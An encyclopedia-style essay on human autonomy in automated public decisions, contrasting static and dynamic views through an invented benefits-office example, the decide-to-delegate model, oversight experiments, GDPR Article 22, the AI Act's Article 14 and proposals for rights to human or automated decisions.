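# Static and dynamic views of human autonomy in automated decision-making

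## Human autonomy, delegation and automated decisions

Personal autonomy is the capacity to direct one's life by one's own values and reasons. The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (rule). The opposite of autonomy is rule by something else, such as another person's threats or tricks, or a habit of obeying authority without forming a view. Autonomy is the standard argument against paternalism (interfering with an adult's choices for her own good) and is central to medical ethics and many accounts of legal responsibility.

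AI matters for human autonomy because hospitals, courts and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them. Guidelines on AI ethics routinely call for respect for human autonomy but differ on what this requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, lists the lack of an agreed definition of autonomy as one reason AI's effects on it are hard to measure.

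### Autonomy as a capacity and as a right

Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own, and do not come from manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency means that she can act on those beliefs and values, which requires real options in matters of practical importance to her life. Either part can fail without the other. A voter whom a campaign has manipulated lacks authenticity, even though she can still choose any option on the ballot paper. If a racially biased algorithm causes a patient to miss out on health care, she lacks agency, though she may know exactly what she wants.

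Sources differ on how competence, the ability to understand a situation and reason about what to do, relates to autonomy. Prunkl lists its loss among the harms to agency and suggests that it might occur as people routinely outsource tasks and decisions to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) identifies competence and authenticity as the two families of conditions that philosophers commonly set for self-government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats competence as underpinning both authenticity and agency. If competence is part of autonomy, someone who loses it loses some autonomy, however many options she still has. But if autonomy in the relevant sense requires only authentic values and open options, she loses a useful skill without becoming less autonomous.

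"Autonomy" can also name a right. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose list the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, counted four meanings of the word: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express sovereignty over oneself. The capacity and the right matter most for automated decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* similarly distinguishes personal autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself, from political autonomy, having one's decisions respected. The right is a claim on other people, and it can remain unchanged in law while the capacity, which varies with health, training and practice, declines.

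Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that the capacity for self-determination gives people a right to respect for their autonomy because it makes a valuable form of life possible, and this value creates duties for others. They ground the right in potential as well as developed capacity. If only people who in fact lead autonomous lives had the right, a society could bring up one group to obey and then deny them the right because they do not govern themselves, and nobody could object that the upbringing itself violated their autonomy. On Laitinen and Sahlgren's account, people are born with the potential, and upbringing and exercise turn it into a full capacity. "Full" here means sufficient, so anyone past a certain threshold has the whole right, and further differences in ability do not enlarge it.

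The threshold in Laitinen and Sahlgren's account implies that an adult whose judgement has grown rusty in some field keeps her full right to decide. But they also count exercising the capacity as part of autonomy, so a person who has it and never uses it falls short. One way of falling short is what they call cognitive heteronomy, in which someone willingly defers to another, without being forced or deceived, instead of forming her own judgement.

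Autonomy also varies in scope. Global autonomy is self-government across a person's life as a whole, while local autonomy concerns one trait, motive or activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general, though some cannot control their smoking. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) uses a concept suited to skilled jobs, domain-specific autonomy, which is the capacity for self-governed action within one realm of skill or expertise. A radiologist who could no longer read a scan unaided would have lost some of this autonomy but might still govern the rest of her life.

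Society often grants a right to people who have shown, at a single point in time, that they have a capacity specific to one domain. In *Design for Human Autonomy*, Pesch, van de Poel and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Joel Anderson's example of a driving licence. The licence is the entrance condition, and whoever holds it may drive where she likes. The driving test shows that she could drive on the day she took it.

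### Decision-makers and decision subjects

Most decisions of public importance could affect the autonomy of at least two people: the decision-maker, who makes or supervises the decision, and the decision subject, whom it is about. The Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* gives the example of software that estimates the risk posed by a criminal defendant. The judge may feel pressure to conform to the estimate, which narrows her freedom to decide. The defendant faces a judgement based on how other people with similar profiles behaved, and only partly on what he did. A remedy for the judge's problem may not help the defendant.

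American doctors and patients face the same problem with NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted to them. According to Buijsman and colleagues, it screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers bought for a pet. The patient may have an innocent explanation that the system does not take into account. Her doctor may believe her and want to prescribe the opioids, but doctors who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences or even being prosecuted.

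More freedom for the doctor does not always mean more for the patient. If doctors could disregard the score without giving reasons, they would keep their discretion, but patients would have less protection against a prejudiced doctor. Requiring doctors to follow the score would leave less room for such prejudice, but also little for the doctors to decide. A claim that an arrangement "protects human autonomy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose autonomy. According to Buijsman and colleagues, research on AI-supported decisions has tended to focus on the people affected by them, and less often on the effects on the people who make them, particularly within their own field of expertise.

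### Automation, delegation and oversight

In an automated decision, a machine's output determines the outcome and no person judges the case. In decision support, on the definition that Buijsman and colleagues use, a person takes an AI system's output as an input to her own decision-making. A hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is decision support because a clinician still chooses what to do about it. The distinction is less clear in practice, since an official who accepts every recommendation without looking at the file adds little more than her signature to what is otherwise an automated decision.

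Delegation means handing a decision or task to an AI system. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, recommends that any delegation of decision-making authority be explicit, intended and, in general, not secret. This is a sensible rule for when an organisation introduces a system, but it is harder to apply to gradual delegation, where staff check the system a little less each month without anyone deciding to stop.

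To describe that sort of change, one has to distinguish what a person can do, how far she has come to depend on AI, and how much work she actually hands over, as *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) does. Here, unaided competence means how well a person decides when the AI is not available, and reliance means the share of decisions in which she follows or uses the AI instead of judging unaided. Reliance can rise for some time before competence suffers, if it suffers at all. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) accordingly treats delegation as a tendency that develops over many similar tasks, whereas some earlier work modelled it as a one-time choice.

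Human oversight covers the ways people monitor, correct or override an automated system. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* defines human supervision as people supervising an application whenever it is running and being able to switch off all or part of it. An organisation could meet that description with a member of staff and a working switch, even if that person could not tell when to use it.

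One well-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises research in aviation and monitoring tasks that found two forms of this bias. People overlook problems that the automated system has failed to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

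Effort and attitude can sway even people who know the right answer or could easily work it out. In this respect, automation bias differs from deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, which researchers have begun to study among doctors and other professionals. An official with automation bias might still decide well when the system is down, which a deskilled official could not do.

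### The benefits office

One invented example is enough to compare views of autonomy. A public office decides who receives a housing benefit. In year one, it installs an AI system that reads each application and recommends an award or a refusal. Applicants can tick a box on the form to have a caseworker decide instead. The caseworker then judges the file from the documents, as caseworkers there have done throughout their careers. Caseworkers can overrule the system whenever they disagree with it, and the manager can switch it off.

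In year six all of these rules are still in force. The box is on the form, the caseworkers can still overrule the system, and the switch works. But the caseworkers have followed the system's advice for years and can no longer judge a case without it. An applicant who ticks the box still gets a person, but that person cannot tell a strong claim from a weak one and either looks up the system's recommendation or guesses.

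The example assumes this loss of ability and is not evidence that it happens in real offices. It also assumes that the system is as accurate in year six as it was in year one, and that nobody deceived the caseworkers or forced them to follow it. Worse advice and manipulation therefore cannot explain whatever seems wrong in year six. The caseworkers have the same right to choose in both years, which leaves open whether they have the same autonomy.

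The applicant's abilities, including her understanding of her circumstances, have not changed, and the law gives her the same choice. If she has lost anything, it is agency, which in Prunkl's account requires meaningful options. In year one the box gave her a second judgement of her case, but in year six it gives her either a caseworker's repetition of the system's recommendation or a guess. One could reply that she still has two options and that the second has merely become a poor one.

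The caseworker, by contrast, has lost an ability of his own. His global autonomy may be intact, since he can still change jobs, vote and bring up his children as he sees fit. But he can no longer form his own judgement about benefit decisions, although his job description assigns those decisions to him. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes more generally how a person may remain formally "in the loop" while her practical capacity to supervise a system, or contest its output, changes over time.

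The manager chose to bring the system in, and she can formally reverse that choice at any time. But if she does so in year six, the files will go to people who cannot decide them.

### The static and the dynamic view

On the static view, an arrangement respects autonomy if, at the moment of decision, people are free to choose between a human and an automated decision and can reverse that choice. The benefits office meets this test in year one, and still meets it in year six as long as the box and the switch work.

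On the dynamic view, autonomy is a capacity that grows or shrinks depending on how much people use it, so an arrangement has to be judged by its effects over time. The office fails this test in year six, and arguably failed it in year one if its way of working was already going to leave the caseworkers unable to judge cases.

Most writers on these questions do not call views of autonomy "static" or "dynamic", but some hold views close to one or the other. Proponents of the decide-to-delegate model, on which people should keep the power to choose which decisions to hand over, are close to the static view. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) is closer to the dynamic view, concluding that for individuals "autonomy preservation is a practice rather than a possession". Buijsman and colleagues use "static" more narrowly, for accounts of authenticity on which a decision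 need only fit the values a person holds at the time, regardless of how she came to hold them.

The two tests also require different evidence. An inspector could apply the static test to the benefits office in an afternoon by reading the form and trying the switch. For the dynamic test, she would have to measure how well the caseworkers decide with the system turned off, then measure it again some years later. To reach a verdict in the first year, she would have to forecast the later result.

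## The static view: keeping the power to decide who decides

### The decide-to-delegate model

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), a European ethics framework, gives the clearest statement of the idea behind the static view. It compared six existing lists of principles for AI, 47 principles in total, and found that four principles from medical ethics covered most of their content: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. It added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

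The principle of autonomy needed some adjustment for AI, because people who adopt AI give up some of their power to decide willingly, whereas patients typically have no choice about losing it when illness takes away their mental capacity. Floridi and colleagues therefore describe respect for autonomy as a balance between the decisions people keep and those they delegate. Under their model, which they call "meta-autonomy" or "decide-to-delegate", people should always retain the power to decide which decisions to take. They may cede a decision when there is an overriding reason, such as efficacy, but they should be able to decide again later. An example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and regain full control of the plane.

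Four of the six lists mention autonomy explicitly. The Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI asks developers to promote people's autonomy and control that of computers. A European advisory group on ethics wanted people to remain free to set their own standards and norms. A House of Lords committee asked only that nobody give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings.

The closest forerunner of meta-autonomy is the human control principle in the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute developed with the attendees of a conference in January 2017. It holds that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to pursue objectives that people have set. Conn (2017) asked several experts about the principle in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene replied that it was unclear what would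 violate it, since people make AI systems and so in some sense delegate everything the systems do. He suggested reading it as requiring people to delegate consciously. For example, the person controlling a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but has decided to leave that to the machine.

The Asilomar principle does not mention taking a decision back. Floridi and colleagues went further and demanded that people make the autonomy of machines "intrinsically reversible". Floridi and Cowls repeated this demand in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). The European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines with a similar requirement in the same year. According to cep's summary in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, human oversight can include the ability to override an AI system's decisions and to decide not to use AI in particular cases.

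### Three conditions and an ambiguity

The model can be used as a test with three conditions. Both a human and an automated decision must be available, the person choosing between them must know how the AI would act, and she must be able to override the delegation afterwards. The second condition comes from the principle of explicability. Floridi and colleagues write that the "decision about who should decide" must rest on knowledge of how AI would act in people's place.

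This makes the test harder to meet than it first appears. In the benefits office, the box on the form meets the first condition, and the caseworkers' power to overrule the system and the manager's switch partly meet the third. But the applicant also needs some idea of how the system decides, such as which facts count against her and how often it gets cases like hers wrong. Without an explanation on the form, she can choose but has little to base her choice on.

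Floridi and colleagues would protect human choice in "at least" significant decisions, but they do not say which decisions are significant. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow a helpful example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A red light interferes with what a driver is doing but hardly violates her autonomy, whereas a restriction on her religious freedom is a serious matter. Whether someone can afford a home is surely closer to the second case, so the benefits office cannot exempt its decisions from the test by calling them trivial.

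It is harder to say who must have the choice. Prunkl notes in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI* that the "humans" in the decide-to-delegate model could be users, operators, citizens or everyone, and that each reading makes radically different demands on design and governance. The pilot decides whether to use the autopilot, for example, while the passengers have no say. The benefits office would have to keep the box on its form if the model protects applicants, but could remove it if the model protects only the people who run the system, because the manager would still have her switch. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity to decide is distributed unequally in society, but they treat this as a question of justice.

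### Why a free choice might be enough

Delegating a decision can be an exercise of autonomy. Prunkl imagines that Sarah, who is unusually busy, asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose whatever he wants. Nobody forced Sarah to ask him, or to eat what he brings back, so Prunkl concludes that Sarah has hardly given up her autonomy. Prunkl thinks the same reasoning applies to AI, as long as the delegation is voluntary and rests on informed consent.

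Prunkl then considers a harder version, in which Sarah cannot find the time and has to ask John for help, so she now depends on him. But everyone depends on other people and on technologies such as electricity, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. Prunkl argues that what matters is whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. This is a good reply to the claim that the caseworkers in year six have lost autonomy just because they need the system. A critic would have to explain what is wrong with this particular dependence.

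Sarah's case is easy, though, because she hands over one shopping trip and will still know how to buy food next week. Prunkl's conclusion is also narrower than the static view. She argues that there is no inherent trade-off between human autonomy and an AI system's ability to operate without human control, but she accepts that such systems can undermine autonomy in other ways, for example by manipulating users or narrowing the options of loan applicants.

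*Self++* (2026), a framework for AI assistance in virtual and augmented reality, gives a more recent account of why delegating to an AI agent might leave a person in charge. The user sets an outcome and some constraints, the AI proposes a plan, and they revise it until the user endorses it. The AI then carries out a policy the user has chosen and has no independent authority. The user can also require more confirmations when a step is new or the stakes are high. Greene had asked how anyone could delegate anything to flexible, open-ended machines without delegating everything, given how much an instruction leaves unsaid. Approving a plan partly answers this worry by narrowing what the user hands over, although approval means little if the user does not understand the plan.

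People do not always have fewer decisions to make when a machine makes some for them. Floridi and colleagues hold that the relationship between human agency and delegated agency is "not zero-sum". They compare AI to the washing machine, which freed people, particularly women, from drudgery and gave them time for other things.

Self-driving cars show both the appeal of this argument and its limits. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, describes how they could make travel easier for elderly and disabled people who now have little access to transport, and give commuters more freedom over where to live and work. But these gains depend on the car deciding when to speed up, slow down or let someone else pass. Driver assistance leaves more of those choices with the person at the wheel, so it doesn't help people who cannot drive. A blind passenger gains a great deal from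 full automation without losing any control she had, but someone who loves driving might not think the benefits worth the loss of control.

The static view lets each person decide what to hand over, and this neutrality between ways of living is one of its main attractions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 scenarios from nine areas of life and found that how much automation they wanted varied substantially by area. Participants who trusted the AI more or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less. In their written answers, participants tended to favour letting AI do much of the work while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. These preferences don't settle what autonomy requires, since people might want an arrangement that is bad for their autonomy. But they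 suggest that a single rule about how much people should do for themselves would go against what many of them want.

Laitinen and Sahlgren are less neutral, since they hold that a person must also use her capacity for self-determination to be fully autonomous. A defender of the static view could answer that this makes one ideal of a good life, self-reliance, the standard for everybody. It is hard to see why it should matter to a public office whether an applicant enjoys making her own decisions, as long as she is free to make them.

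This neutrality has a limit, because the static view rules out irrevocable delegation. Floridi and colleagues approve of "self-nudging", as when someone on a diet decides not to buy chocolate, and call it the only form of nudging that preserves autonomy. A spendthrift might go further and put an AI system in charge of her savings, with no way to take back control. Even if her choice were free and well informed, the arrangement would fail the third condition. So even under the static view, a person's later choices carry some weight, and protecting those choices justifies overriding her present wishes.

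Its last advantage is that when an office fails the test, an inspector can name what is missing, such as a box, an explanation or a working switch, and the office can usually supply it quickly. The condition about knowledge takes more work to check than the other two, because the inspector has to find out what applicants understand as well as what the office has told them.

### An experiment on having a choice

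*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs et al., 2024) tested how people respond when an AI system restricts what they can do. In the study, 274 online participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone flying itself. Towards the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action that would prevent a crash. Everyone saw the same six types of action, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on the participant's group, six, four, two or one of these were available, and the interface greyed out the rest as actions the AI did not recommend.

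In the first nine rounds, one action would save the drone, and participants could always select it. The AI was therefore never wrong in these rounds, and participants with one selectable action could either take the correct action or do nothing. In the tenth round, every action crashed the drone, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. Participants rated their autonomy and the meaningfulness of the task after rounds one, five, nine and ten.

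Participants who could select only one action felt less autonomous than those in any other group. They also found the task less meaningful than participants with two or six actions did. However, they decided faster and more accurately. The number of actions made no significant difference to motivation.

The gap in perceived autonomy between the six-action and one-action groups grew from an estimated 0.45 points on a seven-point scale after the first round to 0.88 after the ninth. Participants had spent only about ten minutes interacting with the system. The comparison stops before the round in which every drone crashed, so that crash cannot explain the growth.

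These results support the static view in one respect, because people notice when they have no choice, and it makes their work feel less worthwhile. However, the participants who could choose lost more drones. Floridi and colleagues would allow people to cede a decision for the sake of efficacy in a case like this, but here the experimenters made that decision for the participants by assigning them to an interface that had already removed their options. If the participants had known how accurate the AI was and picked the one-action interface themselves, the arrangement would have been consistent with the static view.

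The accuracy gain depended on an AI that was always right. Faas and colleagues warn that the gain would be less clear with an AI that makes mistakes, because overseers tend to follow inaccurate recommendations too. Among participants who had at least two actions, the share of correct decisions was about five percentage points higher for each extra point of perceived autonomy. Participants learned after every round whether they had saved the drone, so doing well may have made them feel more in control, and the correlation does not show that feeling autonomous improves performance.

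Having two actions rather than one clearly raised perceived autonomy, but four or six brought no significant further gain. Designers could therefore remove bad options without making people feel constrained. Faas and colleagues point out that they could also keep people content with pseudo-choices that have little practical effect. Feeling autonomous is therefore weak evidence of being autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren likewise separate autonomy from the sense of it, which can be mistaken. The static test has the advantage of not relying on feelings, but anyone applying it must check whether an option changes anything as well as whether it appears on the screen.

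The experiment varied the choice between actions, not the choice between a human and an automated decision. An earlier study by Triparna de Vreede and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues summarise, came closer to varying the latter. Participants who could choose in each case whether to see the AI's advice felt more autonomous than those who always saw it, but they performed worse. Faas and colleagues suspect this was because they used the mostly accurate advice less often. Both studies thus suggest that having a choice can worsen performance when the AI is good.

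Taking choice away also causes problems outside the laboratory. In a case study that Faas and colleagues cite, loan officers mainly entered information into an AI system and passed its decisions on to applicants. Some began manipulating the data to influence the decisions. Official power to override the system would at least have let them disagree openly.

Later work by the same research group suggests that a person needs more than options to oversee an AI system well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants wanted to understand their role clearly, contribute something meaningful, and see how the AI reached its grades. The paper draws on Sarah Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight, which has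 four requirements: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise problems, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. The first two resemble the static view's conditions about overriding and knowledge, but the static view does not cover the last two, which concern the overseer's own state.

People who oversee an AI system can have discretion over their own work but little power over the system. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on its behaviour. They rated their autonomy highly and largely decided for themselves how to do the reviews, but they found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. Their doubt was reasonable,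 since the researchers used their feedback to change the assistant only once. Eight tutors are too few for firm conclusions about oversight in general.

### What "overridable in principle" leaves open

Floridi and colleagues were aware that relying on AI can wear down human abilities. They warn that deskilling in fields such as medical diagnosis and aviation could create dangerous vulnerabilities if an AI system malfunctions or is attacked. They add that delegating important decisions in the wrong way may make people less able to monitor AI systems and to prevent or redress errors, and that the resulting harms could accumulate and become entrenched.

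These warnings appear in the framework's discussion of AI's opportunities and risks, separately from its principle of autonomy. The main worry about deskilling there is safety, such as a wrong diagnosis or a plane crash. Loss of skill is not part of the framework's test of autonomy, so an assessor who followed it could criticise the benefits office in year six for leaving itself helpless if the system failed, and still record that it respected everyone's autonomy. The framework does recommend other safeguards, including a public process for deciding which tasks society should not delegate to AI and a system for monitoring AI products after release, like the one for medicines.

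Much then depends on how we read the requirement that any delegation remain "overridable in principle". It could require only formal revocability, where a rule or a button allows someone to take the decision back, or effective revocability, where someone is still able to take it back and decide well. The autopilot example does not separate the two, because the reader assumes a trained pilot who is awake and has time to act. A pilot without training could still switch the autopilot off, but doing so would be disastrous.

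Even people with the skill to override a system may lack the attention or speed to do so. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous situation is when people sit back because a system works 99% of the time. He was referring to research which found that people stop paying attention and then struggle to refocus when something goes wrong. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy said that people cannot react quickly enough to events in algorithmic trading. A bank could still override the delegation as a whole by shutting down its trading system, even though it could not intervene in any particular trade. The phrase "in principle" leaves open whether people must be able to intervene in single decisions or only stop the whole system, how soon they must be able to do it, and how much they may have to give up.

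If a person's power to take back a decision depended on how well she would then decide, an employer or official could deny her that power by citing her poor judgement. This is a reason to require only formal revocability. Respect for autonomy normally includes letting adults make bad decisions. This defence works well for someone deciding about her own life, but less well for the caseworker, whose bad decisions affect applicants.

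A defender of the static view could also tighten the test while still looking only at the present moment. Floridi and colleagues require the chooser to know how the AI would act. The defender could require the chooser to know how the human would act too, so in year six the office would have to tell applicants that the caseworker will probably guess. Or the defender could say that a guess is not a human decision in the relevant sense, so the first condition fails too. Either change would make the office fail the test in year six, but not in year one, when the caseworkers can still judge a file and everything on the form is true.

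## Rights to a human decision in law and in practice

Several legal systems give people a right to choose between a human and an automated decision about them. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms of this right. People can contest an AI system's decision before a human reviewer, they can opt out in advance and have a human decide, or a government can bar machines from making particular kinds of decisions. The African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some version of the right, often in guidelines on AI ethics.

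An opt-out fits the static view best, because it keeps both human and automated decisions available before a decision is made. A right to contest lets people try to undo a decision afterwards. Excluding machines is harder to reconcile with the decide-to-delegate model, since an applicant who would prefer the machine, perhaps because she fears a prejudiced caseworker, cannot have it. Defenders of an exclusion could treat it as citizens' collective choice, or justify it on grounds other than the applicant's freedom to choose.

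### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a housing benefit would surely have such an effect.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must itself contain suitable safeguards.

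The wording of Article 22 leaves some doubt about whether people have to invoke the right. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq reads the article on its face as a broad opt-out from automated decision-making. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article prohibits these decisions in principle, whether or not anyone objects. On the Court's reading, a human decision is the default, and a person can give it up by consenting to automation.

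The word "solely" is the article's weak point. Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that almost any human involvement puts a decision outside the letter of such a law, so an organisation has an incentive to add a person who approves whatever the machine recommends. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that requires human oversight to be meaningful and more than a "token gesture". In the SCHUFA case, the Court also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the benefits office in year six might be making solely automated decisions, even though a caseworker signs each one.

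Article 22 could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its version of Article 22 would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. In March 2026 the digital rights group EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that the member states' first compromise draft omitted the proposal to weaken the article. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on a final text can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The original Article 22 therefore remained in force in late 2026.

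### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 protects the decision subject, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the people who supervise the machine. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Lobel, 2024, *Automation Rights*), not to give anyone a choice between a human and a machine.

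Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness may not help much, because a caseworker with forty files on her desk still has to make the effort to correct an error.

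No high-risk system has to comply with Article 14 yet. Most of the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended it that year to postpone the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in an annex to the act, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for technical standards on how companies can comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

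In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could criticize the delay for the same reason.

### Rules outside Europe

South Africa has a default ban on solely automated decisions, much like the EU's. Its parliament passed the law in 2013, and the part on automated decisions took effect in 2020, according to Green. Canada's rules for federal agencies require a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high, but they still allow a machine to advise.

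Under rules that California's privacy regulator finalised in 2025, businesses must by 1 January 2027 let people opt out of automated technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those on housing, jobs and credit. However, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. An appeal can protect people less well than an opt-out because it comes after the automated decision, and by the time a rejected tenant wins, someone else may be living in the flat.

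American courts have also limited automated decision-making. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges may not treat a computer-generated risk score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Huq takes this to mean that a human judge must be in the loop. The ruling thus relies on judges to notice when a score is wrong.

### Whether reviewers can do the job

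Green examined whether people can do what such rules expect. He collected 41 policy documents, of which 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten were about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green then compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies call for.

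Some overseers trust the machine too much. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

American judges, by contrast, often depart from algorithmic advice, but typically in harmful ways. In several jurisdictions they frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Because these judges were willing to overrule the algorithms, automation bias cannot be the whole problem.

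Green notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. But he found little evidence that discretion generally improves outcomes, and he argues that "meaningful" oversight does not solve the problem because no policy defined it precisely.

Green separately objects that rights to contest put the burden on people already harmed by a bad decision, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. A remedy can also take a long time, and an applicant who loses her home while she waits has not really regained control over the decision.

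He also argues that oversight rules can do harm. Officials who believe a human will catch the errors may adopt a poor system they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the decision. This matters for the caseworker's autonomy as well as the applicant's, since the caseworker may bear responsibility for decisions over which they have little real influence.

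Green's review dates from 2022, and he found the documents by searching for recent laws and following academic and press coverage, so his counts may not represent oversight policies in general. The later annotation experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports his doubts about error correction, although its participants were not officials deciding real cases. But Lobel cites a study by Amit Haim which found that algorithmic tools improved the work of child welfare caseworkers and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. Both findings could be right, because a tool can improve decisions on average while its users still miss many of its mistakes. A right to contest depends on how often reviewers correct wrong decisions when the people harmed ask them to, which neither study measured.

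### A right to a better decision

If human reviewers often make matters worse, perhaps people should have a right to a good decision instead of a human one. Huq makes the most systematic case for this. He considers high-volume decisions, such as welfare, bail and sentencing, for which the state has enough past data to make useful predictions. That scope excludes many of the matters that courts now settle by trial.

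Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to make reasoned, individual decisions, and harmful effects on society. He argues that none justifies a general right, and that people should instead have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

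In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If it gives each of 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of being eligible, about 800 should be eligible.

Huq generally favors improving a flawed tool over adding human review afterwards, because he doubts that the review will be any more reliable. One of his own examples seems at first to count against this view. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her in error, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. But human decisions can also do harm. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over had a far lower hit rate.

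Lobel goes further and proposes "automation rights", a right to demand AI and a duty to use it wherever it outperforms people. She points out that lawmakers have written many rules that require a human in the loop but almost none that require automation. Aviation is an exception, because planes may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. This rule complicates the example that Floridi and colleagues chose for the decide-to-delegate model, since a pilot in that airspace can switch off the autopilot but is not supposed to.

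Lobel proposes a right to demand an automated decision, which adds an option, so a defender of the static view should welcome it for the same reason she welcomes an opt-out. But Lobel also thinks the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention, which removes an option. That may be justified where one person's choice endangers others, as in crowded airspace, but the case for it is weaker when an applicant wants a caseworker to read her file.

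Automation can also relieve people of burdens. Lobel cites Colleen Chien's proposal that states use algorithms to clear the criminal records of everyone who becomes eligible, instead of waiting for them to apply. Some of them would regain the right to vote. Automatic clearing would avoid the problem Green sees in rights to contest decisions, which help only people who know how to use them.

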